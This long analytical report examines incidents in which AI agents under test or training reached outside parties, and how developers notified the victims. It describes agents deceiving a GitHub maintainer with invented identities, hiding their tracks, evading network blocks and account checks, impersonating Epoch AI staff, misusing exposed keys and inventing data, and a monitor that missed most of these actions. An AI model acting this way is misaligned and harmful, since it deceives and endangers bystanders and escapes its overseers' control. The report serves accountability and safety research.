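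Irregular's point about the logs is fair if someone has to judge each of the model's actions, but checking for connections to outside addresses was easier. If a test is supposed to be offline, any such connection shows that something is wrong, whatever the model is trying to do. Anthropic concedes that testing every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped, and that both companies could have reviewed their records more thoroughly.

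Using another AI model as the monitor might not have solved the problem. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

### Who found the fault, and who told the victims?

Anthropic found the fault only because another company's incident had prompted it to look. It notified Irregular and tried to contact the three affected organisations on 27 July, and it has since notified all the parties affected by the four incidents. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July and had told the other developers by the end of the month. The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) calls the developers' reliance on one evaluator a single point of failure, and one open connection did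 expose outsiders to several companies' models. But that reliance also meant that Irregular knew which other customers to warn once Anthropic had reported the fault.

It is less clear who told the victims of the other developers' models. OpenAI wrote that "affected third parties were notified" but did not say by whom. Google said it had made sure the three companies knew. Irregular wrote that it, too, had "ensured that the affected parties were notified", although The Record reported that Irregular's post left this unclear. An organisation may have heard from the developer, from Irregular or from both, or from neither if each company relied on the other's assurance.

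A client alert on Mondaq advises companies to check whether their contracts require notice of incidents that start in a vendor's environment. This is good advice for developers and evaluators, but it cannot help a breached company that has no contract with either.

An evaluator's loyalty to its customers can also keep the public from learning about incidents. In early August, Irregular declined to say whether other clients had the same problem, The Record reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Irregular had already told Google by then. Later that month, Irregular wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers" before publishing its findings, but Google did not comment for several more weeks. Irregular may well have owed Google confidentiality, in which case the contract protected Google's reputation while the public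 undercounted the break-ins.

### Would a security firm get away with this?

Ciaran Martin, the former head of the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, told Gallagher, Manson and Robertson that many people in cybersecurity would see the Anthropic breaches as "sloppy". He said a mainstream security company could face lawsuits and possibly regulatory action for similar mistakes, because such companies routinely test dangerous tools in sandboxes and others expect them to make sure the sandboxes work. Jake Williams, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, called the breaches at Anthropic and OpenAI negligence.

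Anthropic declined to comment to the reporters, and OpenAI did not immediately respond. The closest thing to a reply is Anthropic's July post, which attributes the incidents to many factors but adds that the company is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Anthropic links this to blameless postmortems, in which engineers study a failure without assigning fault. This is a sensible way to repair a system, but it commits Anthropic only to fixing its tests, not to paying anyone.

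Martin's comparison applies even more directly to Irregular, because it is a security company that sold the tests as a service. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have still continued to work with Irregular, and that few organisations can run such advanced tests. The developers therefore cannot easily punish a careless evaluator by switching to another.

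There is a good case for holding the developer responsible to the victim first, even when the evaluator left the network open. The developer chose the evaluator and agreed to remove the safeguards, and it can use their contract to require security checks and make the evaluator share the costs. A breached company can do none of this and may not know that the evaluator exists. The main objection is that an evaluator shielded from victims' claims might take less care, but a developer that has paid for the evaluator's mistake will have a strong reason to recover the money from it.

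## When may a model be tested on the live internet?

Irregular's tests went online by mistake, but some evaluators connect a model to the internet on purpose. A model may perform worse in an offline test than it would for a criminal using it online, and a developer who relies on the test result may build safeguards that are too weak. However, the people the model contacts online have not agreed to take part in the test, and the evaluator usually can't ask them beforehand because it doesn't know whom the model will contact.

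AISI shares Irregular's view that some tests of hacking ability need controlled access to the internet, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'*. AISI's test in July 2026 gave agents open internet access with the safeguards off. In October, Trajectory Labs, an AI safety research company, ran a different kind of test with the model's ordinary safeguards on. Agents targeted outside parties in both tests.

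### AISI's test of 25–28 July

AISI wanted to compare a new cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) with one it already used. On each range, an agent had to find a protected piece of data. AISI did 122 runs with seven models across the two ranges, including 43 with Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Virtual machines kept the agents away from AISI's other systems.

AISI found that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine runs, about a fifth of its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run. The other five models took none, but they had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each. A model that took such actions in one run out of ten would still have an almost 40% chance of taking none in nine runs, so this is weak evidence that those models were safer.

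Most of the actions were part of one long attack by a single Mythos 5 agent. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the agent first tried permitted methods and failed. It then concluded that the target got its software from GitHub, a site where programmers publish and review code, and looked for a related project to tamper with. It picked one whose developer had no connection to the test, without properly checking whether the target used that project. After getting around GitHub's checks on new accounts, the agent proposed a change containing malicious code and emailed the developer, urging them to approve it.

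The agent had researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them. An outside developer examined the code and warned that it was malicious, but the agent carried on and posted comments to make the change look safe. When a reviewer pointed out problems, it called them an "honest mistake", pretended to fix them and tried to put the malicious code back. AISI adds that the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

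Agents also sent strangers files and messages designed to get the recipients or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. Mythos 5 put a fake payment page online to spread malware and tried to log in to a real developer's GitHub account. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used the instructions.

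AISI has found no resulting harm, which it largely credits to people outside the test. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. They were helping to contain the experiment, unpaid and without knowing it existed. AISI concedes that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases, and that this depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

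### What AISI would do differently

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reading the agent's logs within minutes and soon found the malicious proposal on GitHub. AISI ended every run, isolated the machines and disabled internal access to its most capable models. But the alert came from general monitoring of AISI's systems, and AISI had no monitoring specific to the evaluation. If the agent had sent the same messages over an ordinary connection, AISI might have taken longer to notice.

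AISI traces the behaviour to several causes besides the lack of instructions to leave outsiders alone. The agent kept looking for ways to finish a hard task, and one it found was deceiving people. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

Some of the tasks also looked impossible because their instructions mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 received such instructions in ten runs and tried to attack the forbidden network in seven of them. The mistake doesn't explain all the misbehavior, since AISI also saw it in runs where agents had what they needed to solve the task properly. Like Anthropic's replays, these ten runs suggest that an instruction in the prompt is a weak barrier, although an instruction that left a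 permitted route open might work better.

In response, AISI is building finer controls over what agents can reach from its cyber ranges, and staff will have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It is also adding monitoring that can block an out-of-scope action as it happens. Finally, it will design evaluations to assume that a capable model may go beyond its task, because containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". This includes checking that each task can be solved by the intended route.

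AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so it could have used them here without great technical difficulty. XenoSpectrum reports that AISI has since cut internet access in its capture-the-flag tests.

### Anthropic's October review

On 23 October Anthropic and AISI each published an analysis of why the agents had behaved as they did. Attacks were less common when Mythos 5 recognised the harm early, according to XenoSpectrum. Anthropic told Mythos 5 that it was on the wrong path to its goal and was dealing with real developers, but still found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began", according to the Associated Press. An evaluator who wants to stop a run in progress should therefore cut the connection rather than rely on persuading the agent.

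Anthropic rated the episode about as serious as the malicious package Mythos 5 had published on PyPI. It considered the GitHub attack a somewhat smaller departure from the task, because the model had tried permitted methods first. Anthropic also found that in six of eight other runs it examined, Mythos 5 had repeatedly guessed at the password of the evaluation computer. AISI had said in August that no agent tried to attack its systems. Both statements can be true if the password belonged to the isolated machine the agent was already using, but then AISI's reassurance covered less than a reader might have assumed.

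Both organisations found that newer models do much less of this. Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, but AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were careful only because they recognised that they were being tested.

If AISI's suspicion is right, evaluators have a reason to make tests harder to recognise. The July test gives only limited support for using a real internet connection to do this. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, and in the PyPI incident Mythos 5 had convinced itself that the real internet was a simulation. A live connection can expose strangers to an attack and still leave the evaluator unsure whether the model thought they were real.

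### Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI

Trajectory Labs tested whether agents would break rules when they could not complete a task by following them. It asked agents running Google's Gemini 4 Argon for the official answers to nonexistent problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics run by the research organisation Epoch AI. There were ten of these problems, according to Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni*. The instructions repeatedly told the agents never to stop or give up. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), which retells a BleepingComputer report of 16 November, says the instructions did not tell the agents to hack anything or impersonate anybody.

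This was closer to customer use than AISI's test, because Trajectory left on the safeguards that Google builds into the interface customers' software uses to reach the model. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* (2026) dates the model's release to 13 October, a week before the first incident. Trajectory identified the model, and Epoch has not verified the identification.

On 20 October about 40 agents began searching Epoch's live website for administrators' login details and private records of evaluations on the benchmark. (Punto Informatico gives 80 agents, which may be a total across several tests.) Epoch noticed the activity and set up a message line for the agents to write to its staff. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that in three hours the agents sent 487 messages and made 36,411 requests to a data access point that Epoch had planted as bait. In some messages the agents posed as real Epoch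 employees, and in others as engineers or auditors who needed the benchmark data. They also tried to attack the site's database. Several outlets give the same figures, but they may all have taken them from the BleepingComputer report, so their agreement is weak evidence that the figures are right.

Trajectory discovered this when it read the agents' transcripts, and it told Epoch the next morning. The two organisations agreed to continue on a local copy of the site. On 23 October some agents recognised that the site was a copy, found the real site's address and connected to it. Trajectory blocked that address, and an agent found another. Trajectory then blocked all direct connections, and an agent fetched Epoch's public pages through another company's web-reading service. From 26 October Epoch agreed to take part in further tests, knowing that the agents would have internet access.

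| Date | What Epoch had agreed to | What the agents did to the live site |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October | Nothing | 36,411 requests to the planted access point, 487 messages, more than 200 attempts to open evaluation records, an attempted database attack |
| 23 October | Tests on a copy of its site | Connected directly after leaving the copy, then fetched public pages through an outside service |
| From 26 October | Further tests with internet access | More than 65,000 requests to the planted access point, new database attacks, more impersonation |

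Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) also counts three events in October and states that the agents accessed no private data.

Consent improved Epoch's position, but it did not make the agents behave any better. On 20 October, Epoch's staff had to work out for themselves what was attacking them and had nobody to call. Six days later, they knew who was running the agents and when to expect them, and they could have refused the tests. Requests rose from 36,411 to more than 65,000, but that doesn't show that the agents behaved worse, because the later tests may have lasted longer or used more agents, and the count depends on how attractive the bait was.

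The middle row is the strongest evidence that consent is not enough. Epoch had agreed to tests on a copy, but agents attacked its live site even though Trajectory had tried three times to keep them away from it. Epoch also had no power to consent for the web-reading service.

Not every organisation will be as accommodating as Epoch, which studies AI and had staff who could recognise the agents and wanted to learn from them. A shop owner might never have noticed the visits, and would have had little reason to invite more.

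Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that Trajectory has admitted it should have gotten Epoch's permission beforehand and put more protections in place. Trajectory suspended all its safety tests on 2 November, according to GeekWeek.

### How human testers get permission

Security specialists can already attack other people's computers lawfully through penetration tests, in which a company hires them to break into its systems and report the weaknesses. Before the test starts, the two sides normally put the owner's permission in writing and list the systems that the testers may attack. They also name people who can stop the work at any hour, and agree how the testers will remove anything they leave behind.

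AISI ran its test without permission from GitHub, the maintainer or the strangers who received its agents' messages. GitHub later confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service. AISI could stop the runs, but the maintainer had no way to know that AISI was responsible or whom to contact. AISI came closest to normal practice in its cleanup. Before publishing its report, it worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users the agents had dealt with.

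The agreed list of systems is the part of human testing practice that works least well for agents. Professional testers generally leave out-of-scope servers alone because they could lose their job or be prosecuted for ignoring the list. An agent faces neither consequence, and both AISI's faulty tasks and the events of 23 October show agents reaching systems they were not supposed to reach. An evaluator therefore has to build the list into the network, so that any connection the agent attempts to an unlisted address fails.

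An evaluator could more easily give outsiders someone to call, by registering its test addresses under its own name and publishing a telephone number that somebody answers throughout the test. This would spoil some tests of deception, since a suspicious maintainer could look up the address. For most other tests it would take very little effort, and it would have saved Epoch some investigation.

According to MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026), OpenAI has promised to review how it sets limits on higher-risk tests by outside evaluators, including how it handles requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a test. It also plans to bring together national AI institutes, evaluators and other developers. These are sensible terms for a developer and an evaluator to agree on. But in a penetration test the system owner's signature matters most, and the groups OpenAI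 plans to bring together do not include site owners or open-source maintainers.

### Is this research on people?

Psychologists sometimes deceive the participants in their experiments. Ethics boards generally allow this only when the study is worthwhile, an honest method would not work and the risk of harm is small. They also expect the researchers to explain the deception afterwards. Even then, the participants have usually agreed to be in a study of some kind, whereas the GitHub maintainer had not agreed to anything.

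AISI could reply that it was studying a model and never planned to deceive anyone. Rules on research ethics mostly protect the people whom researchers set out to study, and bystanders can fall outside them. This gap led to a dispute in 2021, when a senior maintainer of the Linux operating system banned contributions from the University of Minnesota. Researchers there had submitted deliberately flawed code to see whether reviewers would catch it. The university's ethics board had classed the study as not involving human subjects, but the reviewers whose time it used clearly disagreed.

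AISI can fairly say that it was surprised in July, but an evaluator who repeated the set-up now would know that some runs were likely to end with an agent lying to strangers. The deception would then be a foreseeable part of the method, so an ethics board should review the test as it would any other study that deceives people. The board would find it hard to approve open internet access, because nobody can limit the harm to people whom the evaluator cannot identify.

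A smaller problem is that an organisation's consent may not cover its individual employees. Epoch could agree to attacks on its website, but the agents also posed as members of its staff. Companies often approve fake phishing emails to their own staff, so an employer's permission may be enough for messages that stay inside the organisation. If an agent might use an employee's name to deceive someone outside the organisation, that employee has a stronger claim to be asked first.

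### Is a live connection worth the risk?

The best argument for live testing is that evaluators can only simulate what they have already thought of. AISI did not anticipate that an agent would invent several people to wear down a maintainer, so it would probably not have built a simulated maintainer for the agent to pressure. AISI found this behaviour in July, which gave developers a chance to address it before more capable models were in wide use. Criminals will connect their agents to the real internet anyway, so supervised testing might prevent many successful attacks, even if it causes a few failed ones.

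Live tests are not the only way to see such behaviour, which weakens this argument. Trajectory also ran agents in environments with no network, where it had placed a fake control that appeared to block the connection. TecnoAndroid reports that the agents tried to disable the control and succeeded in all three complete runs. On a deliberately vulnerable copy of Epoch's site, one agent shared a way round the restrictions and another used it to obtain login details. Trajectory saw these agents break the rules without putting any outsider at risk. Any evaluator can also now simulate the pressure on the maintainer, because AISI has described it, and can pay people to play the maintainers if software is not convincing enough.

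One argument for banning live tests is that they benefit developers and the public but put a few people at risk who never agreed to it. Another is that the evaluators in both cases specialized in AI safety and still lost control of where their agents went. Trajectory itself now recommends strictly isolated environments, even for tests unrelated to hacking.

A complete ban would have a serious drawback, however. Customers would be the first to find out how a new model treats real websites, because they already run agents on the live internet. A ban would also rule out tests like those Epoch agreed to, where the target's owner understood and accepted the risk. And it wouldn't guarantee that tests stay offline, since a misconfiguration can connect them to the internet, as happened at Irregular.

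The two cases support limiting tests on the live internet rather than banning them. Evaluators should use a sealed environment when they have told a model to attack something and switched off the safeguards, or when they have set it an impossible task and forbidden it to give up. Both kinds of test push an agent towards whatever it can reach.

Other tests may use a live connection if the network restricts it to systems whose owners have agreed in writing, and if somebody watches the run and can cut it off. Reading public web pages needs less permission than probing a site for weaknesses, but it needs the same supervision, because Trajectory's agents started looking for passwords when they were supposed to be looking for answers.

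## When do developers tell the organisations affected?

Until September 2026, OpenAI decided whom to tell about an incident based on how its staff classified it. When a model broke into another organisation's systems, OpenAI treated this as a security incident and told the victim, then the public. It treated other unintended behaviour as misalignment, which it regarded largely as a research question and described in research publications such as system cards. Developers publish these documents to describe a new model's abilities and risks. Few people who run small websites read them, and those who did could not have been sure that a passage was about their site.

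### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents first managed to write to DSEWiki, a German site for programmers, on 24 May. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. By 22 June the agents had made roughly 17,000 posts there under more than 3,700 names, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) puts the number of edits at more than 15,000. The agents used the wiki to pass each other answers and links. Some tried to predict the next questions, and some shared ways round OpenAI's network restrictions. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, an agent told the others where to find a backup.

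The outside researchers Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd found the posts in late August while searching the open web for signs of unauthorised agents. The Next Web reports that nobody had tipped them off. They and two colleagues rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, traced about 98.5% of the edits to Microsoft Azure addresses, and found usernames such as "OpenAIResearcher". Their report came out on 4 September, the day Reuters broke the story.

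Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had already known about the episode for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. The researchers' evidence suggests that OpenAI may have known for longer. On 21 June someone on OpenAI's network in San Francisco looked through the wiki, browsing as a person would, and the agents stopped editing the next day. The researchers concluded that OpenAI's staff had probably discovered the agents and shut them down. OpenAI acknowledged the incident on 5 September, 76 days after the visit, but, as Nolan notes, did not say when it had found out.

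Early discovery would also have mattered for Hugging Face. On 27 June, six days after the visit, OpenAI's responders found other agents leaving messages for each other on the company's package service and let the run continue. The responders would have had more reason to take those messages seriously if they had known that agents had just used a public website for the same purpose.

According to Nolan, unnamed employees told Reuters that OpenAI executives had pressured them to keep quiet about the wiki. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but that denial does not cover its executives.

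According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had considered the wiki incident similar to cases of misalignment it had already shared, including in its safety notes on GPT-5.6. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, it said it had followed its usual procedure for a security incident and gone public the day after making the connection. It added that misalignment had begun to affect the outside world in new ways and that its disclosure practices needed to expand.

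The explanation makes some sense for research, since another example of a known behaviour may teach researchers little. But the moderators deleting thousands of posts needed to know who was responsible and whether the posts would stop, which they could not learn from reports about other incidents. OpenAI could easily have told them by posting a message on the wiki, which anyone can edit.

The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki, but would not say when. US Representative Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer.

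### The framework of 16 September

OpenAI published its new rules eleven days after acknowledging the wiki incident. Its page, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, presents the rules as a way to track, investigate and disclose misalignment, and describes six incidents. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI defines misalignment broadly, as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints.

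Any OpenAI employee can flag an incident. The company's safety and alignment teams then look at what happened, what they still don't know and whether it affected anyone outside the company. They also decide whether to publish, so employees of the company that caused the incident judge whether it deserves attention.

The framework divides incidents into three tracks according to how much investigation they need. OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it needs little further investigation, and within 12 if it needs a more technical review. Larger investigations have no fixed timetable. Because the tracks aren't based on seriousness, OpenAI could publish a damaging incident that is easy to explain sooner than a harmless one that is puzzling.

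Incidents that affect outside parties are the most likely to have no deadline. Gulf News lists the possible need to notify a third party among the features of the slow track, which has no deadline. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI would have put the Hugging Face incident on that track too.

This arrangement is defensible because the deadlines are for publication, and an incident with victims often takes longer to describe accurately. OpenAI can still write to a victim while it prepares a public report, as it did with Hugging Face. But it has not promised to contact affected organisations by any particular date.

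The first six reports show the difference between informing the public and informing the affected party. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a case in which a user asked a model for earnings figures. The model searched for exposed API keys (credentials that let a program use an online service), used them without permission and, when it still could not find the figures, invented them. Researchers can learn from a public account of this, but the owners of the keys need a message that identifies the keys so that they can replace them.

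The earliest incident in the reports, in which a model uploaded a file to a temporary hosting service so that it could cite the file, happened in October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The public learned about it eleven months later. OpenAI admits that under its old approach, disclosures were "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" and that it often waited until it had several incidents to report together. Waiting to collect examples is normal in research, but it can leave someone using a compromised key for months.

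OpenAI calls the framework, which is currently voluntary, a first step towards industry-wide standards, and says it will work with other developers, outside researchers and regulators on more objective criteria. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that voluntary disclosure has limits and that he would prefer to expand existing transparency laws. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* points out that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after third parties publicly reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, which distributes packages for the Ruby programming language.

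### Whom OpenAI decided to notify

On 25 September OpenAI said it was notifying outside parties as it found cases, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). It would begin with cases where its models might have bypassed a third party's security controls or made an online service less available, or where misaligned behaviour had harmed somebody's website or service.

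The word "might" means that OpenAI doesn't have to prove a break-in before it writes to the owner. El Urbano de San Carlos' *OpenAI notificó a más 100 organizaciones por fallas en sus agentes*, a second-hand account in Spanish, says the criteria also include cases in which the agents reached no restricted information.

OpenAI grouped the conduct it had found into several categories:

- bypassing access controls, such as a login or a paywall
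- using credentials that somebody had left exposed
- injecting queries or commands, which means entering text that a website then runs as an instruction
- reaching the internal workings of running software that outsiders were not supposed to see
- "agent spam", which means posting material on other people's sites that may alter information there and need cleaning up.

The last category would cover the German wiki, so three weeks after defending its silence, OpenAI had accepted that an agent can harm a website without breaking into it.

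Some of the affected sites belong to governments, universities and public agencies. According to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*, OpenAI partly attributes this to research tasks, which often send models to authoritative sources of public information. Newspapers named the US departments of Commerce and Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission among those affected.

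OpenAI generally withholds names and identifying details when it considers this necessary to protect the affected party, but recipients of its notices may speak publicly. This is a sensible default because a public account could draw attackers to a weakness the owner has not yet fixed, while a ban on speaking would stop the owner from warning its own users. However, an anonymous summary does not help a victim OpenAI has been unable to identify or reach.

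The same update described a different kind of harm. Agents in OpenAI's research environment had sent training and evaluation data to outside services, and the company had removed user images that agents had posted on hosting sites. The people whose images appeared there have a lot at stake, even if the site's owner does not. Someone may have copied the images before the company removed them, so these people have their own claim to be told.

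OpenAI said on 25 September that it had notified "dozens" of parties, and TechSpot reports a total of more than 100 by the following day. Both may refer to much the same group, because "dozens" is imprecise. The total has probably grown since then, as OpenAI expected its review to take months. El Urbano de San Carlos reports that searching the 50 petabytes of data costs more than $500,000 a day in computing. Three months at that rate would cost about $45 million.

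By November OpenAI had also changed how it trains its models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the responsible approach is to train its most advanced models without live internet access. This should reduce the number of new victims, but it doesn't help people whose accounts or websites agents used earlier in the year, who still depend on the search through old records.

### Eighty-four days for the Medicare portal

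On 18 June, an OpenAI agent looking for information about public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to Australia's Medicare statistics portal and opened public files and some private ones. OpenAI identified the incident 54 days later, on 11 August, during a review of its models' activity. It told the Australian government 30 days after that, on 10 September, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*.

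The government therefore heard about the intrusion 84 days after it happened. OpenAI took 54 days to identify it, and another 30 passed before the government heard. Better monitoring could shorten the first period. Shortening the second requires only a deadline for notifying the organisation affected, and perhaps a person responsible for doing so.

OpenAI may have spent those 30 days checking its records. Its staff were also preparing the technical report on Hugging Face, which came out on 26 August. But a first message to the government needed only the name of the portal, the date and a short description of what the agent had apparently done. OpenAI had given quick notice in July, when it told the software company JFrog about a flaw one day after finding that agents had exploited it.

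Australian officials said that the agent had accessed no individual's personal data and that the portal did not handle medical records or individual payments. This doesn't justify the delay. OpenAI could see which files its agent had opened, but the government was much better placed to know how sensitive they were. If a developer waits because an incident looks minor, it is making a judgement that the affected party is usually better informed to make.

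### A false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic disclosed an incident that looks even smaller, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false murder tip through a Philadelphia police website. The tip ended up as spam.

The false tip was worth reporting to the police, though a developer could easily have thought it too trivial to mention, since nobody broke into anything and the police spent no time investigating. The sender of a false tip can't rely on a spam filter to catch it. If the tip had reached a detective, it could have wasted hours or directed suspicion at an innocent person, and the police would have had no reason to suspect that an AI model had sent it. They also needed to know because only they could check whether other false tips had got through.

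The case also shows a weakness in using misalignment as the test for disclosure. Anthropic had told the model to make up tasks and perform them on live websites, so one could argue that the model did what its developer asked and that the fault lay in the design of the exercise. A framework for misalignment might then leave the incident out, even though the police would have had the same false tip to deal with either way.

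### How quickly did other developers write?

The table compares the Medicare and wiki cases with four others from earlier in this report. For each case, it lists the date the developer or evaluator learned of the incident and the date they contacted the outside party.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer or evaluator knew | When the outside party heard | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
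| OpenAI and the German wiki | 24 May to 22 June | Possibly 21 June | Public acknowledgement on 5 September | The wiki's moderators noticed the posts, and outside researchers linked them to OpenAI |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September | OpenAI |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | 24 July | Anthropic tried to contact all three on 27 July | Anthropic |
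| Google and three companies | May | Late July | Google says it made sure they knew | Irregular, after a warning from Anthropic |
| Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI | 20 October | By 21 October | 21 October | Epoch AI |

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and Trajectory told Epoch by the next morning. In both cases the victim had already noticed the agents, so there was little to gain from waiting. Anthropic's case is a better comparison for the Medicare case because Anthropic found the break-ins itself. It tried to contact all three organisations within three days, while OpenAI took ten times as long to tell Australia.

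Even so, most of the delay in Anthropic's case came before anyone at the company knew about the three break-ins, the earliest of which dated from April. A promise to notify victims within three days of discovery would have helped them very little during the months when nobody was checking for break-ins. Most discovery dates also come from the companies, and a company that is slow to confirm a suspicion can appear quick to report it.

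### What outsiders can find for themselves

Outside researchers have partly made up for developers' slow notices. Nightingale's team found the wiki posts, other investigators followed similar traces to more small sites, and the lab Transluce found the failed attempts to hack Library and Archives Canada.

These discoveries are a poor guide to how much remains hidden, because outsiders mostly find what agents do in public. A wiki keeps a history that anybody can read, and the agents on DSEWiki chose usernames that pointed to their developer. When an agent opens private files on a government server, the evidence is in the server's logs and the developer's records, so no researcher searching the web would have found the Medicare intrusion. The cases that outsiders find therefore probably over-represent agent spam relative to quiet intrusions.

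Developers could offer to check site owners' reports of strange activity against their own logs. A site owner usually has the times and internet addresses, so the developer would need to search a few minutes of records instead of 50 petabytes. Such a check could have settled whether the attempts on the Canadian archive came from OpenAI's agents. The developer would have to confirm that the enquirer runs the site, since a stranger could otherwise use the service to learn about somebody else's security problems.

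### Which incidents deserve a notice?

The main argument for a high threshold is that organisations would miss important notices among trivial ones. Agents visit enormous numbers of web pages, and automated programs of all kinds try to log in to ordinary servers every day. A server's owner can do nothing useful with a notice about one more failed attempt. A small organisation might also be alarmed and pay a consultant to investigate an event that caused no damage.

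This is a good reason to leave out harmless visits and most failed attempts, but a weak one for leaving out small incidents that affected somebody, because finding an incident costs far more than writing about it. Once a search costing half a million dollars a day has identified a website and a date, emailing the owner adds almost nothing to the cost. A developer can also send a hosting company one list of all the affected sites instead of writing about each separately.

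A better test is whether the recipient could act on the information. Someone whose credentials an agent used can replace them. The owner of an altered website can check its contents, and an organisation whose access controls failed can repair them before another attacker gets in. If an agent opened private files, the organisation can work out whom they concern. By this test, the operators of the German wiki deserved a notice in June, and so did the Hugging Face users whose tokens agents had used in May. Developers should also report a failed attack if it was persistent or came close enough to succeeding to reveal a weakness.

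Developers also worry about sending notices before they have the facts. An early message may be wrong about which agent was involved or how far it got, and a victim who believes it could stop investigating too soon. But a developer that waits for certainty may not be able to reach it alone. OpenAI made the connection with Hugging Face only because it sent an incomplete message about some credentials and got a reply.

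Evidence can also disappear during a delay, because many organisations keep detailed logs for only a few weeks or months. An owner who hears about an intrusion after 84 days may no longer be able to check what the intruder did, and may already have spent money looking for a human criminal. Police sometimes ask a company to keep quiet about a breach to avoid alerting a suspect, but that is a weak reason for delay when the intruder is the developer's own agent and the developer can switch it off.

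Confidentiality is a stronger argument against publishing the names of affected organisations than against notifying them privately. An organisation may not want customers or attackers to know about a breach, and OpenAI respects this with its policy of withholding names. A private notice reveals nothing to the public. The case is harder when the victim stays silent and its own users are at risk. OpenAI could ask the organisation to warn those users, and could contact them itself if it knows which accounts its agents used.

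These arguments support a fairly low threshold for private notices and a higher one for publishing names. The time limit should start when staff have good reason to believe that an agent affected a particular party, even if they don't yet know how badly. Anthropic's three days look achievable for a first message, which the developer can correct later. The developer can then continue an investigation that takes months without leaving the victim uninformed.

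### What a useful notice contains

A notice should let the recipient begin checking without having to negotiate for basic facts. It needs to include:

- the name of the developer, and of any evaluator that ran the test
- the dates and times of the activity, with the time zone
- the internet addresses, usernames and accounts that the agents used, so that the recipient can search its logs
- what the agents read, copied, changed or added, with the developer's confirmed findings kept apart from its guesses
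- which credentials the recipient should replace, identified without printing them in full
- where any copied material went, who else could have seen it and whether the developer has deleted it
- whether the activity has stopped, and how the developer knows
- a named person who will answer questions and can supply the relevant logs.

The developer should also say what it plans to publish and which authorities it has told. A public body may have to answer questions from journalists, and it will answer badly if it first learns about the publication from them.

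Most notices can be short. In June, OpenAI could have sent DSEWiki a few sentences saying that OpenAI's agents had made the posts, giving the date it stopped them, and offering to help with the cleanup. The notice about the Medicare portal needed more detail, including a list of the private files and how the agent reached them, but OpenAI could have sent the list after the first warning.

Some recipients will be hard to reach. Anthropic had contacted only two of its three affected organisations by the end of July, and a hobbyist's website may list an email address that nobody checks any more. The developer can then try the site's hosting company or the national agency that handles computer security incidents. OpenAI's written policy for reporting flaws in other companies' software allows for recipients who can't be reached or don't respond. But according to El Urbano de San Carlos, OpenAI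 was still working on its guidelines for notifying affected organisations after it had contacted more than 100 of them.

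## What must be reported by law, and to whom?

OpenAI could choose its own criteria for warning outside parties because the main AI laws in the EU, California and New York leave such warnings to the developer. These laws require developers to report to a public authority. Data-protection and cybersecurity laws sometimes require a warning to the people affected, but that duty usually falls on the organisation that suffered the breach.

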